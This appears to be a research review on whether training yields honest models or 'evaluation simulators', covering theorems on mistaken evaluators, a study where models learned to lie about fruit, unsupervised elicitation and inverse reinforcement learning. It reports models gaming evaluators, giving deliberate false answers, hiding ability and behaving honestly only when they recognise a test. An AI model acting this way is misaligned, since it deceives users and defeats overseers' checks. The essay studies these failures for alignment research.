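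Rewarding true answers would encourage honesty even without these conditions. If a true answer earns one point and a model gives sunshine a probability of 60 per cent, answering "sunshine" earns 0.6 points on average by its own estimate and any other answer earns less, so its best strategy is to give its best guess.

Economists use similar reasoning to design auctions. If the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, each person does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This incentive exists only when something is at stake, so the auctioneer has to hand over the object. A model that answers users' questions after training usually gets no reward for its answers. Its developers want training to give it an aim that keeps it honest even without a reward.

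### Training with a mistaken evaluator

The developers can reward only answers that the evaluator believes are true. Friedl and colleagues add the evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator makes its best guess from its own information, and the model earns one point if its answer matches that guess.

Suppose training consists of 10,000 questions, and 200 of them ask about days when the wind gauge was frozen. The evaluator relies on the gauge and accepts "no wind" for those days. The model can recognise icy days from the temperature and rainfall, and has good reason to think they were windy. A truth-teller that gets the wind right every time will agree with the evaluator on 9,800 questions and score 98 per cent. A perfect simulator of the evaluator will answer "no wind" on the icy days and score 100 per cent.

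The result is different if the evaluator makes the same number of mistakes at random, because no model can predict them. On any given question, the evaluator has a 98 per cent chance of accepting the true answer, so a simulator will give that answer too.

| Evaluator's mistakes in training | Truth-teller's score | Simulator's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 2% of questions, in a pattern the model can learn | 98% | 100% |
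| 2% of questions, at random | 98% | 98% |

A pattern in the evaluator's mistakes doesn't always change which answer scores best. If the evaluator were wrong on only 40 per cent of icy days, and the model couldn't tell which ones, the true answer would still earn more points on average. Friedl and colleagues therefore call mistakes learnable only if, given what the model can observe, the answer the evaluator is most likely to accept differs from the one most likely to be true.

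Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. To earn the maximum score, the agent must answer "no wind" on icy days. It doesn't believe this answer, because a robustly capable agent has an accurate picture of the world.

They conclude that the agent is an evaluation simulator, but they prove this only for training questions on which the evaluator is predictably wrong. A model could also score 100 per cent with the rule "tell the truth, but on icy days say there was no wind". It would count as dishonest, because the definition allows no exceptions, but its answer about sunshine could still be its own best guess. Whether training produces this model or an evaluation simulator again depends on which is easier to learn. A single exception is easy to learn, but if an evaluator makes hundreds of different mistakes because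 of one false belief, the belief is probably easier to learn than each mistake separately.

In 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues deliberately trained models with a mistaken evaluator. The models answered questions about short passages, and some of the questions concerned fruit. The researchers built two automatic evaluators from Llama 2 7B, a small model with public weights. They trained one with correct labels and the other with the labels for fruit questions reversed, so that it approved false answers about fruit. They then used the mistaken evaluator to train several other models on about 2,600 examples.

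The models learned to give false answers mainly to questions about fruit. Larger models targeted their false answers better and needed fewer fruit questions to do so. One version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 read that apples are round, answered that they are square, and confirmed its answer when asked if it was sure.

Hofstätter and colleagues also looked for signs that the models didn't believe their answers. After reading that apples have low potassium, the trained GPT-3.5 answered that they have high potassium. When the passage said they have high potassium, the model answered that they have low potassium. It must have used the passage to contradict it both times. Other examples were less clear. The model answered that bananas are green and suggested an apple to a child who wanted to paint something yellow, but then recommended a banana to an artist who wanted a splash of yellow. The researchers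 described this evidence as anecdotal.

The experiment shows that models can learn an evaluator's mistakes from quite small amounts of data, although fruit questions made up at least 25 per cent of each mistaken training set, compared with 2 per cent in the weather example. It doesn't show that the models learned to simulate the evaluator, because a model following the rule "tell the truth except about fruit" would have earned the same marks.

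The models trained only on fruit questions didn't simulate the judge. After this training, only 13 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers were truthful on a test in which half the questions were about other things. Even if all its true answers were about other things, it answered about three quarters of those questions falsely, although the mistaken judge would have wanted the truth. It seems to have learned to give false answers in general. Two example questions with correct answers, neither about fruit, were enough to raise its truthfulness to 27 per cent, and that of a similarly trained Llama 2 7B from 15 to 48 per cent.

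### Training with a perfect evaluator

Developers could try to avoid this problem by using only training questions that the evaluator is sure to mark correctly. But if the evaluator would make mistakes outside training, then training that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent (Theorem 5.2).

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals. One gives a point for the true answer, the other for the evaluator's answer. In training the two answers are always the same, so any way of answering that is best for one goal is best for the other. Outside training, the two answers differ on some question. For example, the evaluator might accept "sunny" for any warm, dry day, while the model has learned that warm, dry days without wind are usually overcast at this station. An agent that pursues the evaluator's answer everywhere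 will give the wrong answer about those days, but training doesn't rule it out because it gets full marks there.

The title *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is stronger than this result. The theorem shows that such training cannot guarantee an honest agent, but it could still produce one, and might even do so often. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if it may produce either one "for all the developers know". Training that produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000 could still meet this definition if the developers couldn't rule out getting the other agent.

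Certainty is also more than almost any practical method could provide. No clinical trial proves that a medicine will be safe for the next patient, but doctors still have good reason to prescribe it. To decide whether to rely on a model, we would want to know how likely training is to produce a simulator, and the theorem doesn't give that probability.

The theorem also assumes that the model and the developers use the same variables. This makes honesty easier, because a model that already represents sunshine and wind needs no translation map. The argument that simulation is simpler because *c* is long therefore doesn't apply, but the model could still be a simulator. Without the assumption, that argument would apply again, and it would be unclear what counts as an honest answer when nothing in the model's picture of the world corresponds to the question.

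Indifference is the easiest assumption to doubt. Real training algorithms implicitly favour some models over others, and developers know something about how their models turn out. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. The theorem doesn't apply to training that favours honest answers, but developers would need evidence that theirs does. The theorem also covers only training that gives feedback on a model's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internal workings.

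### From easy questions to hard ones

The most direct evidence about this bias would come from training models on easy questions and testing them on hard ones, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation. The results so far are mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on how well models do on them. Training on one level helped less the further the test questions were from that level, whether easier or harder. This held across model families and sizes.

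*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found more encouraging results for planning tasks. Models trained only on easy tasks, such as three-step plans, also improved on longer ones with every training method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A form of reinforcement learning did best. Scores still fell as the tasks became more complex. When the same kind of procedure appeared in a different form, performance barely improved and sometimes got worse.

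These experiments mostly measure ability, so a model's success or failure doesn't show whether it is honest or simulating the evaluator. An honest model may fail to find a five-step plan even when it tries as hard as it can. A simulator would also try to answer the hard questions correctly, because the evaluator knows the answers.

To tell the two aims apart, researchers need hard questions that the evaluator would get wrong. Friedl and colleagues describe a test in which a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The researchers then show it code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest model that detects a fault will report it, while a simulator will predict that the engineer would approve the code.

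### Training without an evaluator

Another approach is to remove the evaluator. Unsupervised elicitation is training or prompting a model to answer well without giving it any correct answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method that labels a set of claims as true or false using only a pre-trained model. It searches for the labels with the highest value of

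score = *α* × (sum of log *P*(label | claim, all the other labelled claims)) − (number of contradictions),

where *P* is the model's own probability and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. Labels score well if the model could guess each of them from the rest, which suggests that they all follow a single idea. The penalty for contradictions prevents trivial solutions, such as calling every claim true. Two different answers to the same sum, for example, can't both be right.

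The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label most likely under the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Occasionally it also keeps a change that lowers the score, so that the search doesn't get stuck too early. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

This method was as accurate as training on correct labels when tested on mathematical solutions and on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues initially doubted such good results, so they repeated the experiments with the labels removed from the files, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code.

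They also tried a task that people find difficult, deciding which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five people averaged 60 per cent on the test questions. The method reached 80 per cent, the same as training on correct labels. A model predicting human answers would have done much worse, so the method evidently drew out something the model had learned that people hadn't. This is the best evidence here that simulating people isn't always easiest for a model.

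*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why such methods can work. Many rules fit a small set of correct answers, so a learner needs some way to choose one. Searching for coherent answers favours the rules that are simplest to describe given what the pre-trained model has already learned. This preference helps if "true" is a simpler idea for the model than "what an evaluator would accept", though false answers can also be coherent.

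Wen and colleagues showed how much the method depends on this prior. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun.

They also used it to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this chatbot scored about as well as one trained with professional human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. But the scores came from a reward model that Anthropic used in production, so they measure how well the chatbot satisfied an evaluator rather than how honest it was.

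Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods under less favourable conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tried both prompting two Llama 3.1 models and probing the models' internal activity. Some methods used no correct answers, while others learned from easy examples.

In one test, each math problem had a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The methods were therefore especially likely to track somebody's agreement instead of truth, an error that would turn an honest reporter into a simulator.

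A similar problem arose with prompts about whether public statements by politicians and others were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out whatever distinction is most prominent in the model, even if the prompt is about a different one.

Learning from easy examples had one clear success. Given a random safe sequence of computer commands and a random malicious one, a probe trained only on comparisons between numbers ranked them correctly 87 per cent of the time in the larger model and 67 per cent in the smaller one. The methods that learned from unlabelled commands never exceeded 75 per cent when at least 99 per cent of those commands were safe, as they would often be in practice.

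The methods were also overconfident about questions without a factual answer. When the researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements, the scores were about as extreme for the value judgements as for the mathematics, so a user couldn't have used them to tell which questions the model could answer.

Combining methods helped in some tests but not reliably. Unlike Wen and colleagues, Canavan and colleagues didn't retrain the models, so their results don't show that the earlier method would fail in the same way. The results do show that success on standard tests is weak evidence of a general bias towards the truth. The researchers could detect the failures only because they had the correct answers. Developers who used such a method to find AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice might not discover that it didn't work until something went badly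 wrong.

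## Inferring an objective from behaviour

Since developers can't be certain which aim their training has produced, they might try to infer it from what the model does. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this idea. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, an observer starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward that the behaviour would maximise.

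Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that moves between states, such as the squares of a grid. In each state it chooses an action, which determines where it is likely to go next. A reward function *R* gives each state a number, and rewards count for less the longer the agent has to wait for them. The agent's policy specifies its action in every state. If the agent always does what is best for it, then in every state

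value of the chosen action ≥ value of any other action,

where the value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. The observer knows how the environment works, so each choice becomes a condition on *R*. Any reward that meets all the conditions is a possible explanation of the behaviour.

A model that answers each question in a single reply is a simple case, because each question is a state, each answer is an action, and no further state follows. If we assign rewards to answers and the weather model answers "warm", the observer learns only that *R*(warm) ≥ *R*(cold) for that question.

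Many rewards fit any given behaviour, but some of the differences between them are harmless. Suppose a model earns 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. If we add 5 to both rewards, or multiply both by 100, the model still does best by telling the truth. For any positive number *a* and any number *c*,

average of (*aR* + *c*) = *a* × (average of *R*) + *c*,

so the action with the highest average reward stays the same. Amin and Singh compare rescaling to counting money in cents instead of dollars. They remove both ambiguities by setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, which turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

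A reward that is the same everywhere also fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. No experiment can rule out this explanation, so Amin and Singh assume that the agent's reward is not the same everywhere.

### Choosing the environments

Other ambiguities matter more, because the possible objectives would lead to different behaviour in other environments. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, gives a smaller reward and the agent goes through it whenever this doesn't make the journey longer. An observer who sees only this maze can't tell which is true, but one who can move the walls might find that the agent goes to *y* instead when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four. This would show that *y* is rewarding and roughly how rewarding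 it is.

Amin and Singh prove that an observer with complete control over the environment can identify the reward as precisely as they like, apart from the harmless ambiguities. The procedure has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. The observer puts the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Each choice shows which state the agent prefers, so half the candidates drop out in each round.
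2. Place the remaining states between these two. In each one, the observer offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If the agent accepts a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of the best state, its current state is worth at most 0.5. The observer then tries 25 per cent, and so on.

With eight states, the observer needs three rounds to find the best state and three to find the worst. Six more rounds are enough to estimate all the other values to within 0.01, because the observer can test every state in the same round. For *d* states and a permitted error of *ε*, the number of rounds grows only with log(*d*/*ε*).

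Real observers have less control, so Amin and Singh also propose a rule for choosing from a limited set of environments. The observer picks the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining possible rewards. They tested this on simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. Even the best attempt to infer the rewards from a single maze was off by more than 5, on average, for the square it got most wrong. Using the rule to choose more mazes was effective at identifying the rewards.

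Someone who questions a chatbot can also choose the situations it faces. But the proof assumes that the agent does what is best for it in every environment. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider this assumption unlikely to hold for agents based on language models.

### Any reward fits an agent of unknown rationality

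If the agent might be irrational, an observer has to infer both its reward and its planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's knowledge, skill and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't separate the two using behaviour alone. They were writing about human preferences, but the proof also applies to AI models.

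Suppose a model answers only two questions about a certain day, whether it was warm and whether it rained, and can answer only yes or no. It answers that the day was warm and that it did not rain. Each row of this table combines a planner with a reward:

| Planner | Warm: yes | Warm: no | Rain: yes | Rain: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent: picks the answer with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
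| Anti-rational: picks the answer with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Indifferent: gives these two answers whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The competent planner answers "yes" and then "no", because 1 is more than 0. The anti-rational planner gives the same answers, because −1 is less than 0. The indifferent planner gives them by definition. All three combinations therefore fit the model's behaviour perfectly. We could also replace the zeros in the last row with any numbers, so the behaviour doesn't exclude any reward, even one for lying.

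The observer has already seen everything this model can do. More questions or environments wouldn't help, because a planner that minimises −*R* always makes the same choices as one that maximises *R*. Amin and Singh's experiments therefore can't distinguish the competent planner from the anti-rational one.

Even the competent planner in the table doesn't allow for mistakes, because its reward is for whatever the model answers. If a model reported no wind because its gauge had jammed, we would have to conclude that its objective was to report no wind. To conclude instead that its objective was to describe the weather and that it made a mistake, we need a planner that is competent in most situations but not all.

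This result is less of a problem for deciding whether to rely on a model than it may seem. If we knew how a model would answer every possible question, we wouldn't need to know which combination of planner and reward produced the answers. But the combinations lead to different predictions if the model changes. If developers made the planner more rational without changing the reward, a competent model would keep giving the same answers, whereas an anti-rational one would start to give the opposite answers. We also see only part of a real model's behaviour, and an indifferent planner that fits that part could do anything on other questions.

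### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They then argue as follows:

1. Given any planner and reward that fit, we can compute the behaviour by applying one to the other. A program for the behaviour therefore needs at most a few more bits than a program for the planner and reward.
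2. Given a program for the behaviour, we can produce any of the three combinations in the table with a few extra bits. For the competent planner, for instance, we add "pick the answer with the highest reward" and "give a reward of 1 to whatever this program answers".
3. All three are therefore within a few bits of the simplest combination that fits.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few bits. So even if the simplest combination were the right one, its opposite would be almost as simple.

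Suppose the shortest program for a model's behaviour takes 10,000 bits, and each combination in the table takes 30 more. If the combination we intend takes 10,050 bits, it is 20 bits longer than each of the others. A prior that halves with every extra bit then makes each of the others 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable as the one we intend.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the intended combination is longer for people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To separate what these people wanted from their bias, we would have to specify the size of the bias in each case, and their behaviour doesn't determine it. The argument is weaker for a model that answers questions, because "It reports whatever is most likely, given these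 readings" might be the shortest way to generate its answers. But the combinations in the table would be only a few bits longer, so simplicity would give us little reason to prefer the intended one.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. In an invented language where the single symbol "0" stands for "wants to tell the truth and makes the usual mistakes", the intended combination would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing both, take only a few bits. They acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. Goodman's "grue" raises the same difficulty, since it looks simple or complicated depending on the words we start with.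 But if we choose a language because it makes the intended answer short, we are assuming the answer we set out to infer.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They are beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and we can't get them just by observing the agent. People rely on them whenever they judge what someone else wants. Inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses an action more often the more reward the action brings. This excludes the anti-rational planner, but it misleads us when an agent keeps making the same mistake. For example, if frost always jams the wind gauge, a model that keeps reporting no wind on frosty days will seem to want to report no wind on those days.

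If we don't know an agent's beliefs, its behaviour can also be rational under two opposite rewards. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which he can beat only if he holds two particular tens. She calls rather than folds. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think, based on his confident play, that he has the tens. We could learn more by seeing what she does when she knows his cards. If Alice were a computer program, we could also check whether the program estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided its variables mean what their names suggest.

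### Separating ability from effort

One way to learn about an agent's planner is to measure its abilities separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score at full ability − random score).

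On this definition, a weak model that does its best scores 1, but it would usually score lower than a strong model on MacDermott and colleagues' predictive measure.

In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of roughly 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues use its errors there to simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the main task. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated full-ability towers average 16.8, and the model's real towers average 16.2. The real towers beat random ones by 1.2 centimetres and the simulated towers beat them by 1.8, so the model's goal-directedness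 is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.67.

Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to estimate block heights as part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are mainly useful for demonstrating the method.

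Developers could use the same approach if the weather model reports no wind on an icy day. They could ask it separately whether the gauge was frozen and how windy such days usually are. If it answers both questions correctly, it probably didn't lack the knowledge to give a better report. But it may still have failed to put the two facts together, or have been aiming at something other than the truth. Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. They point out that training may also have taught the model to keep its outputs short, which could look like a lack of effort. The method also assumes that the model tries hard in the separate tests. If the model hid its ability there, the method would overestimate its goal-directedness.

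### A competent agent with a known goal

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume away most of these problems. They assume that the agent is competent, that observers know the utility it is trying to maximise, and that the agent knows the exact effects of each decision in the environment where the observers have seen it act. They ask what the agent will do when the environment changes. This depends on the agent's world model, which its behaviour only partly reveals.

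In the main example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease and tries to make as many patients well as possible. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at a healthy level. The table shows which treatments work for each type according to two possible world models, A and B.

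| Type | Blood pressure without the second drug | Works without it (A and B) | Works with it (A) | Works with it (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Unhealthy | 1 | Neither | 0 |
| 3 | Unhealthy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Healthy | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Unhealthy | Neither | 1 | 0 |

Without the second drug, the two world models lead to identical observations. Treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the AI prefers treatment 1 whichever model it uses. With the second drug, an AI that uses model A expects treatment 1 to work for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. An AI that uses model B expects treatment 1 to work for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. Observers can't tell which model the AI uses, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

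We can still put limits on what the AI believes. The second drug makes no difference to the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure was already healthy. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them, which contributes 0.4 and 0.2 to the overall success rates. The other 60 per cent of patients could add anything from 0 to 0.6 to either rate, so the rate is between 0.4 and 1.0 for treatment 1 and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Bellot and colleagues report these same bounds. Both are negative, so the AI could prefer either treatment.

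Their theorem states exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. If the agent has no other information about the patient, some alternative's lowest possible success rate must be higher than the decision's highest possible rate. Suppose 90 per cent of patients already had healthy blood pressure. Suppose also that 80 per cent of all patients both had healthy blood pressure and would be cured by treatment 1, compared with 20 per cent for treatment 0. With the second drug, treatment 1 would work for 80 to 90 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 to 30 per cent, so the agent would certainly not choose treatment 0. Observing the agent in several environments can narrow these ranges further. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, observers can't rule out any decision.

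These bounds allow for every world model that fits the observations, however strange, and don't indicate which is most likely. An AI's prior may make some world models much more likely than others, so its behaviour could be more predictable than the bounds suggest.

Behaviour is less informative if the goal is also uncertain. Suppose the AI has learned to pursue a substitute for patients' health, and the substitute is present in at least 90 per cent of cases where the patient is well. The bounds then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the substitute has no known connection to health, both bounds fall to −1, so the observations give no information about the AI's preference.

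### Recovering the objectives of language models

Researchers have also tried inverse reinforcement learning on language models, mostly to see whether it can recover an objective they already know. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models to avoid toxic language, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. They then looked for a reward that would score the trained models' outputs higher than toxic text. The best reward they recovered identified toxic sentences with 88.5 per cent accuracy. They also used a recovered reward to retrain the earlier version of the smaller model. Its measured probability of toxic output fell from about 12 per cent to 6 per cent, compared with 7 per cent under the original reward.

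The recovered rewards were not unique. Eight of them classified text about equally well but scored it differently. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Some of these differences may not matter, such as a constant added to every score. Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as an advantage because it gives developers several rewards to choose from. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know which reward a particular model is pursuing.

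Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep track of this uncertainty instead of choosing a single reward. They assume that a text's reward is a weighted sum of its features, *θ* · *φ*, where *φ* lists the features and *θ* their weights. For each prompt, they compare an output from the trained model with one from an earlier version. If the two differ in their features by Δ*φ*, the probability of preferring the trained model's output is

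1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*α* × *θ* · Δ*φ*)),

where *α* is a fixed scale. Bou and colleagues start with a wide distribution over the weights and update it in five rounds. It became narrower in every round. When they trained a model with the reward inferred in the first round, it produced repetitive text that broke off abruptly. With rewards from later rounds, the text was fluent and its toxicity fell about as much as with the original reward. The inferred reward was also more uncertain for unusual texts, which is a useful warning.

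But a narrower distribution doesn't necessarily separate rival aims. Suppose one feature of an answer is that it is true, another is that the evaluator would accept it, and the two always occur together in the data. The formula then depends only on the sum of their weights, so an objective that puts all the weight on truth fits the data as well as one that puts it all on acceptance, and more data of this kind won't separate them. The approximation Bou and colleagues use treats the weights as independent, so it would show both becoming more certain even in this case.

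The same problem affects the toxicity experiments. Training used the classifier's verdict as the reward, and the recovered reward matches that verdict. The model may be avoiding toxic language, or only language that the classifier labels toxic. Bou and colleagues suggest that their method can verify what language models "are truly trying to achieve", but these experiments don't show that it can.

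*Learning from Failures* (2025) describes a method that concentrates on pairs of outputs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or with low confidence, and reports that this leaves fewer rewards that fit the behaviour. As with Amin and Singh's choice of mazes, the most useful cases are those where the remaining explanations predict different behaviour.

### Questions on which rival aims disagree

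Testers can find such cases for a question-answering model by listing the aims it might have and looking for situations in which those aims lead to different answers. The table does this for a question about whether a certain day was windy, where the true answer is yes.

| Situation | Aim: describe the weather | Aim: repeat the dials | Aim: give the answer the evaluator would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
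| The gauge works | Windy | Windy | Windy |
| The gauge has jammed and only the model knows | Windy | No wind | No wind |
| The gauge has jammed and the evaluator knows it was windy | Windy | No wind | Windy |

If the model never made mistakes, one question from each of the two situations with a jammed gauge would separate these aims. Suppose instead that it follows its aim 90 per cent of the time and that its mistakes are independent. When the model alone knows about the jam, an answer of "windy" favours the aim of describing the weather over each of the others by 9 to 1. Three such answers favour it by 729 to 1.

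The testers need to know that the day was windy, perhaps from a second gauge the evaluator never saw. They also need to check that the model knows about the jam, which they can do by asking about it separately, as in Everitt and colleagues' tests.

Even if the model does well, it may be following a rule such as "tell the truth when someone could check, and otherwise give the answer the evaluator expects". Obviously checkable questions can't expose this rule, so testers could ask about sunshine on days for which they have secretly obtained a record. They would choose days when the evaluator would expect the wrong answer and the model has enough information to know the right one. An honest model will then give the true answer, while a model following the rule will give the one the evaluator expects, unless it recognises the test.

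Suppose the testers ask ten of these questions, an honest model would get them all right, and a model that follows the rule gets a question right only if it recognises it as a test. If it recognises each question independently, the results are:

| Chance of recognising each question | Chance of ten true answers | Odds in favour of honesty from ten true answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | About 1,000 to 1 |
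| 80% | 11% | About 9 to 1 |
| 95% | 60% | About 1.7 to 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

In practice, the evidence would probably be weaker, because a model that recognises one of the questions is likely to recognise the others. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about inverse reinforcement learning. Proofs that an observer can identify an agent's reward typically assume that the agent behaves the same way however the observer collects the data. If a model reacts to being tested and observers see only a limited amount of its behaviour, they may not be able to identify its objective from that behaviour.

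For some questions there is no record to obtain, even secretly, but testers can still compare the model's answer with the one the evaluator would accept. If the model answers "overcast" when the evaluator would accept "sunny", it is probably not simulating that evaluator, though it may have tried and made a mistake. The testers still can't tell whether "overcast" is the model's honest best guess or an answer that serves some other aim. If the model answers "sunny", they learn even less, because an honest model might give that answer too.

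## Unknown priors and attempts to supply a known one

If nobody recorded the sunshine last Tuesday, even an honest model's answer about it depends partly on the model's prior. A standard formula, which *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses to study how language models weigh evidence, shows how much. Suppose a forecaster begins by expecting a fraction *m* of days to be sunny, and holds this view as firmly as if it rested on *w* days of records. After *n* recorded days, of which a fraction *f* were sunny, the forecaster's probability that the next day will be sunny is

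(*w* × *m* + *n* × *f*) ÷ (*w* + *n*).

The table compares two forecasters, one who initially expects 30 per cent of days to be sunny and one who expects 60 per cent. For both, *w* is 10 and half of the recorded days are sunny.

| Recorded days | Prior's share of the prediction | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 60% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| 990 | 1% | 49.8% | 50.1% |

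The weather station never records sunshine, so its model stays in the top row no matter how much temperature data it gets. That data helps only if the model already links sunny days with warmer temperatures. It may have learned this link from places where someone recorded both, but using it here still means assuming that this station is similar to those places.

The finished network has a prior about the world, such as how often the sun shines. The training algorithm also has a prior, over which network training will produce. That second prior affects whether developers get an honest model or an evaluation simulator.

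### Universal priors

Ideally, a learner would have a prior that works reasonably well whatever the world is like. Mathematicians have defined priors that do this in one sense. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a prior gives to a sequence of observations *x*, such as a month of weather. The prior *P* is universal if, for every prior *Q* that a computer program could calculate, there is a positive number *c* such that

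*P*(*x*) > *c* × *Q*(*x*) for every sequence *x*.

The number *c* may depend on *Q* but not on *x*, so the probability *P* assigns to *x* is never smaller than *Q*'s by more than a fixed factor. The best-known universal prior, from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, is the distribution of a random program's output. If we choose each bit of the program by tossing a coin, any particular program of *L* bits has probability 2⁻ᴸ. For a given *Q*, *c* is then roughly 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is the length of the shortest program that calculates *Q*.

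Suppose *L* is 10, so that *c* is 1/1,024. If *P* gave each day's actual weather only half the probability that *Q* gave it, then after ten days the probability *P* gave the whole sequence would be 1/1,024 of *Q*'s, which is the limit. *P* therefore can't predict this badly for more than ten days. Given enough data, any two universal priors lead to nearly the same predictions.

But *c* can be extremely small. If *Q* takes 10,000 bits, *P* could predict this badly for almost 10,000 days, so the inequality guarantees very little to someone who has checked 300 answers. It also guarantees little about facts that nobody observes. If two theories predict the same temperatures but different amounts of sunshine, temperature records will never change the odds between them, so a learner that starts out favouring the wrong theory will keep favouring it.

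### A better prior inside a poor one

In 2020, Christiano argued that using a poor prior could be dangerous as well as wasteful. His argument begins with an inefficient programming language in which every character has to be written ten times. A program that takes 1,000 characters in an ordinary language takes 10,000 in this one. But someone could first write an interpreter, a program that runs programs in the ordinary language. If the interpreter takes 100 characters in the ordinary language, the two lengths are

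direct: 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 characters
through the interpreter: 10 × 100 + 1,000 = 2,000 characters.

The interpreter saves space for any program longer than about 111 characters. If the language has only two characters and we choose each one at random, the indirect version of the 1,000-character program is 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to come up as the direct one. So a learner that starts with the inefficient language will mostly explain its data using the better one, and the arithmetic behind this step is sound.

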